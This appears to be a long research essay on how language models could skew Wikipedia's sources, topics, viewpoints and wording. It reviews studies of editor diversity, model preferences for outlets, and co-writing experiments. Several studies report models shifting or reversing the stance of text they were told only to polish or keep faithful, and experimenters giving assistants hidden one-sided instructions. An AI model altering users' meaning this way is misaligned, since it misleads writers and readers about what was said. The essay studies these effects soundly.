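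Arguments between those who stay can still improve an article. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much the editor worked on liberal and on conservative subjects, and measured the polarisation of an article's editors by the spread of those estimates. Politically balanced teams produced higher-quality articles than like-minded ones. The effect was strongest in politics but also appeared in science.

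One possible reason, judging from the talk pages, is that polarised teams had longer debates, stuck more closely to the substance, and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often. This is the best support for Zuckerman's view that visible quarrels make Wikipedia reliable. But a high-quality article can still be biased, even if it is long and well sourced. Balanced teams may also form on articles that were already attracting many capable editors.

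### Who edits, and what they leave out

Editors who disagree about politics may still have much else in common. This causes systemic bias, a skew that comes from who the editors are rather than from any one bad edit.

Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, examined the most active editors of English and Arabic Wikipedia articles between January 2021 and March 2025. The study appeared in December in a Ukrainian academic journal about encyclopedias. It covered 40 English articles on settled subjects, 40 English articles on controversial ones, and 20 Arabic articles for comparison. Across 800 article-editor pairs, 14.2% of the editors publicly identified as female. Where location data were available, 67.9% were in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan.

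These figures are rough because many editors don't state their gender, so the real share of women may be higher, and because a prolific editor can appear in several pairings. Still, the figures fit the male share of 80–90% that Yasseri gives.

The content has a similar imbalance. Houtti, Terveen and Johnson (2023), in *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms*, report that women were the subjects of 19.5% of English Wikipedia's biographies in April 2023. Researchers attribute much of the gap to self-focus bias, the tendency to write about what is familiar. One editor, who noticed that the article on menstruation was missing from a list of priorities, admitted, "I wouldn't have even thought to add it." Editors aren't solely responsible for the gap, since publishers also paid more attention to men for centuries.

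Houtti and colleagues then tested whether editors avoid such subjects or just don't come across them. They used SuggestBot, a program that recommends articles to editors based on their past edits. Among 82,650 recommendations to 375 editors in 2021, the odds that a recommendation led to an edit were about 1.5 times as high for a woman's biography as for a man's. In a three-month experiment, the researchers replaced some recommendations with relevant articles on neglected subjects. Editors took up recommendations about as often as before, and more of the resulting work went to the neglected subjects.

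This weakens the idea that topic skew reflects what editors want. It also shows that a tool many editors use can shift which topics they choose without resistance. SuggestBot's experimental version broadened coverage. A tool that learned only from past edits would tend to reinforce existing gaps, and its users would have no particular reason to object.

### A few editors do much of the work

In the variance formula, *n* is the number of contributions, but contributions by the same person share that person's lean. In the article on the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, the top tenth of contributors supplied more than 60% of the content, according to research that Greenstein and Zhu cite. Another 69% of contributors edited it only once or twice. So an article with hundreds of contributors may be mostly the work of a few dozen.

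Attention is just as uneven between articles. Among the political articles that Greenstein and Zhu collected in January 2011, 3.3% had received half of all revisions. The argument that editors correct one another's bias depends on scrutiny, and the rest of the encyclopedia gets much less of it. A model's bias would be spread thinly across many articles, so most of it would fall there.

Discussion is becoming more concentrated too. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) compared article editing on English Wikipedia with activity on talk pages, in messages between editors and on policy pages from January 2001 to July 2025. Participation in discussion and governance has declined relative to article editing, most of all in governance, and a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of this work. Editors also move less often between writing and discussing. The 2008 estimate that 40% of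 edits went to coordination is therefore probably too high for today.

Reeves and colleagues found little evidence that generative AI changed these long-term trends, which began well before ChatGPT, so language models don't explain the decline in discussion. But models have arrived as fewer people do the work meant to catch their errors. Even the formal procedures often fall short. An analysis of 7,316 requests for comment found that many achieved less than they could have because editors lacked the confidence to close them and act on the result.

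A small core of editors isn't necessarily biased, and experienced editors may enforce the neutrality rule better than newcomers. The risk of bias is greatest where people disagree and only a few keep editing. Baker and colleagues found that small groups dominated the discussion more often on controversial articles than on settled ones. The Arabic articles they studied had fewer edits, fewer reverts and less active debate than the English ones, but a sample of only 20 Arabic articles can only hint at what happens in smaller editions. Little debate on a talk page may mean either that editors agree or that no one who disagrees is taking part.

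### Editions with one faction, one author or one program

Some language editions have gone without diverse editors for years, which makes them useful cases for judging what diversity does.

For most of the 2010s, a group of nationalist administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia. Administrators are volunteers with the power to block other editors and lock pages, and this group used that power against people who objected. Articles played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War. The edition had talk pages, edit histories and a neutrality rule throughout, but they did not correct the slant while one faction decided how to apply them.

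Serbian Wikipedia, in a closely related language, had politically divided editors. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian editions, treats this polarisation as a strength despite the quarrels it causes. It cites Shi and colleagues to argue that opponents debate for longer and produce articles that present several points of view. The comparison covers very few communities, which also differed in other ways, but its findings are consistent with the larger statistical studies.

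On Scots Wikipedia, by contrast, a single editor skewed the edition as a whole. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written thousands of its articles, largely in English with altered spellings. There was no sign of bad faith. Each article could pass for Scots with a reader who didn't know the language, and the edition had too few fluent editors to notice the errors, which all went the same way because one person had made them.

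A program called Lsjbot wrote most of the Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Created by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, it generated millions of short articles from databases, mainly about places and living species, making the edition one of the largest in the world by number of articles. The topics depended on which databases existed, not on what Cebuano speakers wanted to read about. Lsjbot filled in templates and was not a language model, but it shows how much one program can determine an edition's topics when few people are writing alongside it.

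### Two critics of Wikipedia's neutrality

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, has long accused it of bias against conservative and religious views. In July 2026, to support this claim, he asked Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 to choose ten broad "culture war" topics, read the opening of Wikipedia's main article on each, and find the two most clearly biased statements. He then asked for ten more topics. After a few rounds of correction, he published the results for all twenty in *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia* (Sanger, 2026) and concluded that Wikipedia should stop calling its policy neutral.

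Some points on the list are fair. Claude observed that the opening on abortion-rights movements describes what their members hope to achieve, while the opening on anti-abortion movements describes only what their members oppose. Several openings report damaging claims with phrases such as "it has been linked to", without identifying who makes the link. These complaints are about tone and attribution, which the neutrality rule covers.

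The exercise can't show how common bias is, though. Sanger asked for two biased statements per article, so Claude had to find them or replace the article. It dropped five candidates, including the articles on gun control and cancel culture, and replaced them with others, so all twenty articles in the final set contained statements it judged biased. Claude also chose the topics, and many were movements or beliefs whose followers are mainly conservative or religious. Using a model as the judge is a further problem, because Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models can have a consistent lean in what they count as neutral. Sanger checked the quotations, but the verdicts still depended on what he had asked for.

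The deeper disagreement is over the baseline. Sanger objects that the article on intelligent design calls it pseudoscientific before explaining it. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) had set out the opposing position nine months earlier in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*. Most of them work for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they too have a stake. They argue that Wikipedia's neutrality policy calls for an impartial summary of reliable sources, even when those sources overwhelmingly take one side. By that standard, giving a rejected theory equal space would itself be biased. Sanger would reply that the standard only moves the bias into the choice of sources, and he proposes renaming the policy "the establishment point of view".

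The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, is itself in a dispute with Wikipedia, whose editors rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict after a 2024 debate. The ADL's *Damage Done* (October 2026), a follow-up to its report *Editing for Hate*, argues that bias still shapes Wikipedia and that the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. The Wikimedia Foundation had said that the ADL's data in the earlier report did not support its conclusions.

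Whether or not the ADL is right about those editors, a ban only prevents future edits. The text they have already written stays until somebody changes it. Greenstein and Zhu found that most articles keep their original slant, which suggests that this can take a long time. The same would apply to text written by a model that editors stopped using.

### The kinds of skew that disagreement reduces

Research has shown that diversity among human editors reduces **viewpoint skew**, at least in articles about American politics that attract many editors. Even in those articles, the correction is slow and incomplete, and much of it happens across articles rather than within them. The evidence comes from partisan language, which opponents readily notice, so it doesn't extend to mistakes that editors of any party might share, like the one in the dopamine summary.

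The evidence on **source skew** covers the reliability of sources but not their variety. According to research that Johnson and colleagues cite, once editors judge a source unreliable, the median time it is likely to stay in an article falls to about a third of what it was. This correction works across the whole project. But the finding doesn't show whether editors spread their citations fairly among reliable outlets, and none of these studies shows that politically mixed editors do so.

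Disagreement between editors has not been shown to reduce **topic skew**. Editors can argue over an article only once it exists. Gaps in coverage have narrowed mainly because volunteers counted what was missing and then organised campaigns to fill it in.

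## What one model favours: sources, topics, viewpoints and wording

A researcher can measure a model's bias before any editor uses the model. The basic method is to give the model many versions of the same choice, changing one thing at a time, and count how often it picks each option.

To test whether a model prefers newspaper A to newspaper B, a researcher can show it two equally good reports of one event, label one as A's and the other as B's, and ask which is better. The researcher then swaps the labels, and also the order, in case the model favours whichever report comes first. With 100 different pairs of reports, a model that ignored the labels would pick A about 50 times, with a standard error of 5. If it picks A 60 times, the label probably matters. The pairs have to differ because repeating one pair 100 times would mainly measure the model's preference between those two reports. Editors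 should do the same task to provide a human baseline.

Few studies include that last step, so most of the leans below are measured against an even split or the original text. How far they exceed what people would do is often unknown.

### Sources

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used the label method on twelve models from six developers. They attached the names of different news outlets to stories with the same meaning and asked the models which story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, had strong preferences among outlets, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models had weak ones. When models had strong preferences, they tended to rank the outlets similarly. Editors who use different companies' models could therefore still favour the same outlets.

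The researchers then tested the models on real news from AllSides, an American site that collects left-wing, centrist and right-wing reports on the same events. For each of 3,855 events, the models saw one report of each kind and chose one. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the choices, and when the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted with them. The models chose right-leaning stories much more often when those stories carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

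Judging a source by its outlet's name can be reasonable. Wikipedia's editors do it too, and record their verdicts in the list of disputed sources. Some of the models' preferences were also sensible. They chose medical papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time, but chose computer vision papers with the same label 19% of the time. Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it was given the service's name, but in only 53% when it was given the X handle.

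A good test of source skew would compare how often a model picks each of the outlets that Wikipedia's editors already grade as reliable. A model that avoids a tabloid agrees with the editors, but a model that nearly always picks the same one of twenty reliable papers produces the thousand citations. Khan and colleagues' results make such a preference likely but don't measure its size. Their models also chose among stories that the researchers supplied, whereas a chatbot that an editor asks to find a source chooses from what its search engine returns.

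How often an outlet appears in the training data doesn't fully explain its ranking. In ten collections of training text, Fox News occurred with the phrase "journalistic standards" more often than CNN and the BBC did, yet it ranked low and they ranked high. Later stages of training also matter, since two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences. An audit of one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

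Asking a model which outlets it trusts is an unreliable way to learn which ones it favours, because the rankings that models gave when asked often differed from those implied by their choices. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when it chose between stories.

### Topics and ideas

A model's preference for certain topics shows most clearly when a request leaves the choice open. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. They also gave models 100 other open-ended requests from real users. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. In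 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

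Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a sculptor, the next most common comparison, in 18.4%. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) They dispute that the answers form two clusters, because the rest is a long list of rare ideas, but they accept that one idea dominates. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects they tried, so 80% is near the upper end of the range. "Time is a river" is also an old human cliché. Neither study collected metaphors from people for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much more repetitive the models are than people.

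Metaphors are only loosely comparable to encyclopedia topics, but editors who ask a model which articles are missing, or what a section should cover, are making the same kind of open request. If most of them get the same first idea, less common ideas will rarely become articles.

Models can also change which aspects of a subject get attention. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared peer reviews of about 9,000 papers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that detection software classified as human-written and one that it classified as model-generated. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list clarity among a paper's weaknesses. The generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to comment on whether it would scale up.

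Both sets of reviews covered the same papers, so the papers can't explain the difference, but reviewers who rely on a model may differ from those who don't. The generated reviews also gave higher scores. The paper's abstract puts that difference at a full point, but the averages in its text, 4.43 and 4.13, differ by 0.3 points on a scale that runs to ten.

### Wording and meaning

Most editors who use a model to polish a paragraph probably expect its meaning to stay the same. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this in two ways.

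They first asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Of those 55, 28 were light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with the model, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 were heavy users. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. Light users, who mostly asked the model for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of the group without AI.

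The 68.9% is a relative increase, not the share of heavy users who became neutral. The comparison was also only partly random, because participants were randomly given access to the model but chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other group was.

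The second test has a proper human baseline from 2021, before ChatGPT, when 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five different instructions, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

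The researchers used embeddings to plot how far and in which direction each revision moved an essay. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. All three models moved the essays farther and in a common direction, into a region of the plot where no student's essay had been. Based on their reading of the essays, the researchers describe this direction as support for self-driving cars. Because the models' changes share a direction, averaging the essays would not cancel them out as it would partly cancel the students' changes.

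The researchers report common shifts even when they asked only for grammar corrections. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's correction changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason.

The grammar result is weaker than it sounds because, in the main version of the test, the models also saw the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims, evidence and reasoning. A model that changed the argument may have been following those comments. By one measure in the appendix, grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with the comments, but by only 0.012 and 0.013 without them. The instruction that the researchers call "minimal" told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so large changes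 under that instruction are unsurprising.

An editor who asks only for grammar corrections should therefore expect a much smaller shift. That shift would still matter across a whole encyclopedia if it always went the same way.

Some of the other changes would be harmless or even welcome on Wikipedia. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% as they removed the students' personal stories, and encyclopedia articles shouldn't have a personal voice anyway. The same models used 37–54% more positive words, which would be more of a problem in an article about a company or a technology.

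### What models treat as neutral

A text halfway between two positions can break Wikipedia's neutrality rule when reliable sources overwhelmingly support one of them, so a shift towards neutral essays may not suit Wikipedia.

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models can apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule. They had models label edits from real disputes in which a Wikipedia editor had rewritten a sentence for neutrality. The models labelled at best 64% of the edits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 tended to call edits biased, and Mistral-Medium tended to call them neutral. The experiment covered only biased language, which is narrower than whether an article gives each view its due weight.

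The models often flagged strong words without accounting for who had used them. GPT-4 flagged a sentence saying that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, because it treated the insult as the writer's own opinion. An editor who followed such advice everywhere would remove accurate reports of harsh criticism along with real bias.

GPT-4 did better when it rewrote sentences that an editor had already judged biased. On 200 such sentences, under four sets of instructions, it removed on average 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It changed about 14 words per edit, compared with fewer than four for the editors, and mostly added words, while the editors mostly cut them. In one case, an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", while the model made many other changes.

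These figures use the editors' judgments as the standard, but the editors weren't always right. One sentence said that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The human editor changed this to "treats", which is even more favourable to the clinic, while one of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat".

The researchers also showed both versions to 147 American crowdworkers without saying who had written which. They judged the model's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. The crowdworkers were ordinary readers who had been given a short lesson in Wikipedia's rules, and the model's extra polishing may have swayed them. Readers can therefore prefer a rewrite even when it goes well beyond what the rule required.

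The models in this test are old, but newer models still change too much. Abdulhai and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's revisions changed word frequencies nearly three times as much as the students' revisions did.

### Viewpoints on contested subjects

Newer models still shift the opinions expressed in text they edit, though apparently by less. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's social media posts on 13 contested subjects, or to turn people's arguments on those subjects into posts. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Software scored each text's stance before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

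All nine models moved opinions in consistent directions, and models from different companies mostly moved them the same way. For instance, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, shifted posts towards feminism and against atheism. To be cautious, the researchers based their main results on posts that stayed on the same side, since users would probably notice a complete reversal, but they also counted the reversals. The table compares Gemma with GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the nine models and the only one without public weights.

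| Subject | Gemma: against → for | Gemma: for → against | Luna: against → for | Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

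Luna reversed the stance of far fewer posts than Gemma did on most subjects, and on atheism the pattern disappeared. But Luna still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into arguments for it, and almost never did the reverse.

Some of these reversals are surely scoring errors. The software correctly classified about 82% of the human posts on feminism and 83% of the arguments on gun control. A post's tone may also affect its score. If angry posts tend to oppose feminism, making one calmer could change its score even if its position stayed the same. But some reversals are unmistakable. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post that called abortion murder, the new version ended with a pro-choice hashtag.

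The study didn't have human copy-editors improve the same posts, so it compares the model's versions with the originals but not with human edits. Encyclopedia articles also contain less opinion to soften than tweets do. The most similar case on Wikipedia is a paragraph reporting criticism of a policy. A model could make that criticism milder while the editor is thinking about grammar.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also compared these shifts with the models' answers when asked for their opinions. The correlation was moderate (0.41). The models' answers favoured atheism, for example, but their edits shifted posts against it. Like the findings on news outlets, this result means that a project should test a model on the job it will do, not just with a questionnaire about its politics.

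### When edited text is edited again

A small shift can grow if people keep reading and responding to text that the model has edited. Tsirtsis and colleagues analysed this with a standard model of how opinions spread. In each round, each person's opinion becomes a mix of their original view and the average of what they read from others. The researchers added an AI that edits everything people read, moving it part of the way towards the AI's own position.

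Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. People give their original view a weight of 0.2 and what they read a weight of 0.8. The AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. In the first round, it shifts the average post by 0.03. Readers then adjust their opinions slightly and write new posts, which the AI shifts again. The average opinion eventually settles at about 0.586, a change of 0.086, which is nearly three times the first shift.

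Let *s* be the weight that people give their original view and *k* the share of each opinion that the AI leaves in place. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final change is the first shift multiplied by

(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *k*))

In the example, *s* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.9, so the multiplier is 2.9. If people are more stubborn and *s* is 0.6, the multiplier falls to 0.6, so the group's final shift is smaller than the shift from the AI's first edit. In simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, where Gemma edited posts about abortion for 60% of the users, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the first.

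These are calculations about a social network, and nobody has observed the effect in real users. On Wikipedia, cited sources have the same effect as stubbornness, because an editor who checks a paragraph against them moves it back towards its original position. The danger is repeated polishing without that check. If ten editors in turn ran a paragraph through a model that moved it a tenth of the remaining distance towards the model's preferred position each time, it would end up 65% of the way there.

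### A lean from one line of instructions

People other than a model's developer can also make it favour certain viewpoints. On X, a feature called "Explain this post" uses Grok to add context to users' posts. X publishes the instructions that Grok receives, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could give them to Grok 4.1 Fast themselves. They used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and collected 1,170 statements of context, which GPT-5.4 classified.

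For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's view and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's view and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated answers about the same posts, the researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only one, a call for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", made a significant difference to the gap. It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

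The posts dated from 2016 and covered only one subject, so the result is weak evidence about Grok's politics in general. But it shows that whoever writes a tool's instructions can bias its answers in the same direction for all users at once. Outsiders could trace this bias to the instructions because X had published them, but they couldn't do that for a tool whose instructions are secret.

### Whether several models cancel one another's leans

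Using several models can offset one model's bias only if their biases differ. ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, for example, had different biases when they judged neutrality. Models also differed in a shopping test by Khan and colleagues, where some gave more weight to price and others to customer ratings when picking sellers on Amazon.

The models in these studies were more alike on the matters most relevant to an encyclopedia. They tended to rank news outlets similarly, moved opinions on contested subjects in similar directions, and revised the students' essays the same way. Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to open-ended requests. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", although companies in different countries had trained them.

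The objection about answers to the same request applies here too. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, which matches the bottom of that range. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett is better evidence because it compared models with people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, on creative tasks, the study found different models' answers resembled one another much more than different people's answers did.

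*Correlated Errors* covers questions with right answers, where similarity is easier to interpret. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more possible answers to each question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but choosing models from different companies reduced the agreement only slightly.

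This also limits how well one model can check another. When the researchers used a model to grade other models' answers, it scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A second model checking a draft for bias could similarly miss a bias it shares with the first.

Shared preferences also affect what gets left out. The researchers simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. A newspaper that most models rank low could be overlooked in the same way, even if every editor used a different model.

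Using several models can still be better than using one, because they may not share quirks such as GPT-4.1 Nano's trouble with handles on X. But a project would have to measure how much the models' biases differ on its own tasks, because the number of companies that made them is a poor guide to this.

### Whether instructions can remove a lean

The evidence suggests that users can change these tendencies by giving a model specific instructions, but that general instructions often fail.

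Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but the instruction did little to reduce the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave models the text of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which made no significant difference to how accurately they detected bias. The instruction to preserve the user's meaning did not prevent the shifts that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured.

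Instructions that name a concrete goal worked better. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to look for a low price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time instead of 48%. Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to take various political viewpoints when editing posts, and the slant of its edits changed as expected. As the viewpoint became more conservative, its usual shift in favour of abortion rights weakened and then reversed.

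Changing the prompt can also make answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried a different way of sampling words from the models, but most answers stayed very similar, so they concluded that developers need to help fix the repetition through training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this sampling method may not increase variety at all, and that changing the prompt reliably increased it. The models already gave the rarer metaphors for time in some answers, so a prompt only had to make them more frequent.

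A model told to change less also misses more of the biased words. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make only necessary edits, the share of its removals that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47% under the simpler of their two methods, but the share of the editors' removals that it reproduced fell from 77% to 67%.

Before writing a corrective instruction, someone therefore has to measure which way the model leans and by how much, or the instruction may do nothing or overshoot. They also have to test it again whenever the model changes. Hiding the names of outlets is more reliable, because a model can't favour a name it isn't given. But this also hides information that editors need to judge a source, so it is suitable only for choosing among outlets they have already approved.

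Even a well-tested instruction helps only when people use it. A project can build one into its own tools, but many editors use ordinary chatbots and write their own prompts, so they get whatever lean the chatbot has by default.

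## What reviewers catch when they judge one suggestion at a time

Even if a model leans one way, an editor has to accept its text, and other people can still reject it. The argument's fourth premise is that the lean survives this review because people don't reject slanted suggestions more often than other suggestions. Researchers have tested this in experiments with deliberately biased writing assistants. X provides a much larger test, because volunteers there now rate thousands of model-written notes every month.

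### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences for a mock Reddit discussion on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested text whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant praise social media for half of these people and criticise it for the other half.

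Another 500 people then classified the sentences. The unaided writers were slightly critical: 38% of their sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Opinions also shifted, with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant saying in a survey afterwards that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.

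The writers did filter what they were offered. A quarter accepted no suggestions at all, and those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer than those who agreed. But a rough calculation suggests that this removed little of the lean. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants' full-sentence suggestions averaged a little over 0.8 towards their own side, and about 37% of the sentences in the posts contained some of the assistant's text. If all those sentences had carried the full lean, each assistant would have moved the posts by about 0.3. The actual shift was 0.29. (The match is partly luck, since people had written parts of those sentences themselves, and the assistant may also have influenced the sentences they wrote alone.)

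People who took more time shifted less. The shift was 0.38 among those who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, though slower writers may have differed in other ways. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in Science Advances in March 2026, tested whether warnings help. It had 2,582 participants, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and votes for felons, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others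 about it afterwards. Attitudes still shifted, and Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the suggestions had a stronger effect than a fixed text and shifted the views even of people who accepted none of them.

That is bad news for a project that hopes to solve the problem by telling editors to be careful. But the finding concerns people's attitudes, and an editor whose opinion has shifted may still cut a slanted sentence because the sources don't support it. The warning was also general, whereas editors who know that a model overuses a particular outlet can look for that outlet.

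In all these experiments the researchers made the assistant one-sided on purpose. *Reactive Writers* (2026) uses a similar assistant and the same question about social media to study how people come up with ideas. It points out that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer, so the problem may not be limited to deliberately biased ones. But a model that leans slightly by accident would presumably move people less than one instructed to argue a case. The participants also had no sources to check, no neutrality rule to follow and nobody to revert their edits.

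People are less likely to adopt a suggestion once they have their own answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change theirs. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed. An editor who drafts a sentence before consulting a model is in a similar position. If editors accepted a third of the model's suggestions, then by the formula for the thousand citations, a third of the excess would still get through.

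### How Wikipedia editors check a model's text

Wikipedia's experienced editors check more than the writers in these experiments did. In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025), 16 editors who had used language models for their edits described their process. The experienced ones asked whether a suggestion improved the text, verified it against sources, and rewrote it in Wikipedia's style. One checked every word. Another had the model answer again to see whether its answer changed, and compared several chatbots. These last two checks would expose random errors but not a bias that the chatbots share.

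Reviewers did catch one bias. Several had noticed that models write too positively, with phrases such as "it's one of the best", and they toned the text down. This fault breaks a rule they know well, and they can see it in a single sentence.

The same editors were more open to suggestions about what to cover. One said of the articles he had created with AI, "I probably would not have created them." Another was editing an article on a vegetable when ChatGPT proposed a section on a hybrid of it. He confirmed that the information was correct and added the section. This was a good check of accuracy, but he couldn't learn from it whether ChatGPT proposes the same kind of section to everyone.

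Newcomers found checking much harder. One said that even after several readings he couldn't tell which parts of a model's text to remove. An editor with 20 years' experience predicted that a new user would "just accept, accept, accept". The interviews suggest that other editors catch some of what newcomers miss, because they quickly spotted and rejected newcomers' machine-written drafts. They were less likely to notice when experienced editors had used a model. One interviewee received praise for copyediting that ChatGPT had done.

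Reviewers mostly stop text that looks machine-made. Bias is more likely to get through in well-edited prose, and the people best able to produce such prose make the most edits. This is an inference from 16 volunteers' accounts of their own work, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether any bias remained in the articles.

### How Community Notes approves a note

On X, contributors propose notes on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors decide whether each note is approved when they rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X publishes the ratings. Since September 2025, developers have also been able to run AI writers that propose notes, but only people can rate these notes.

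X doesn't count the ratings as votes. It uses a bridging algorithm, which approves a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, give its central equation. The algorithm predicts each rating as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how much more generous than average this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the part of the note's appeal that neither generous raters nor shared viewpoints explain. This is the note's helpfulness score, and if it is high enough, X shows the note to everyone.

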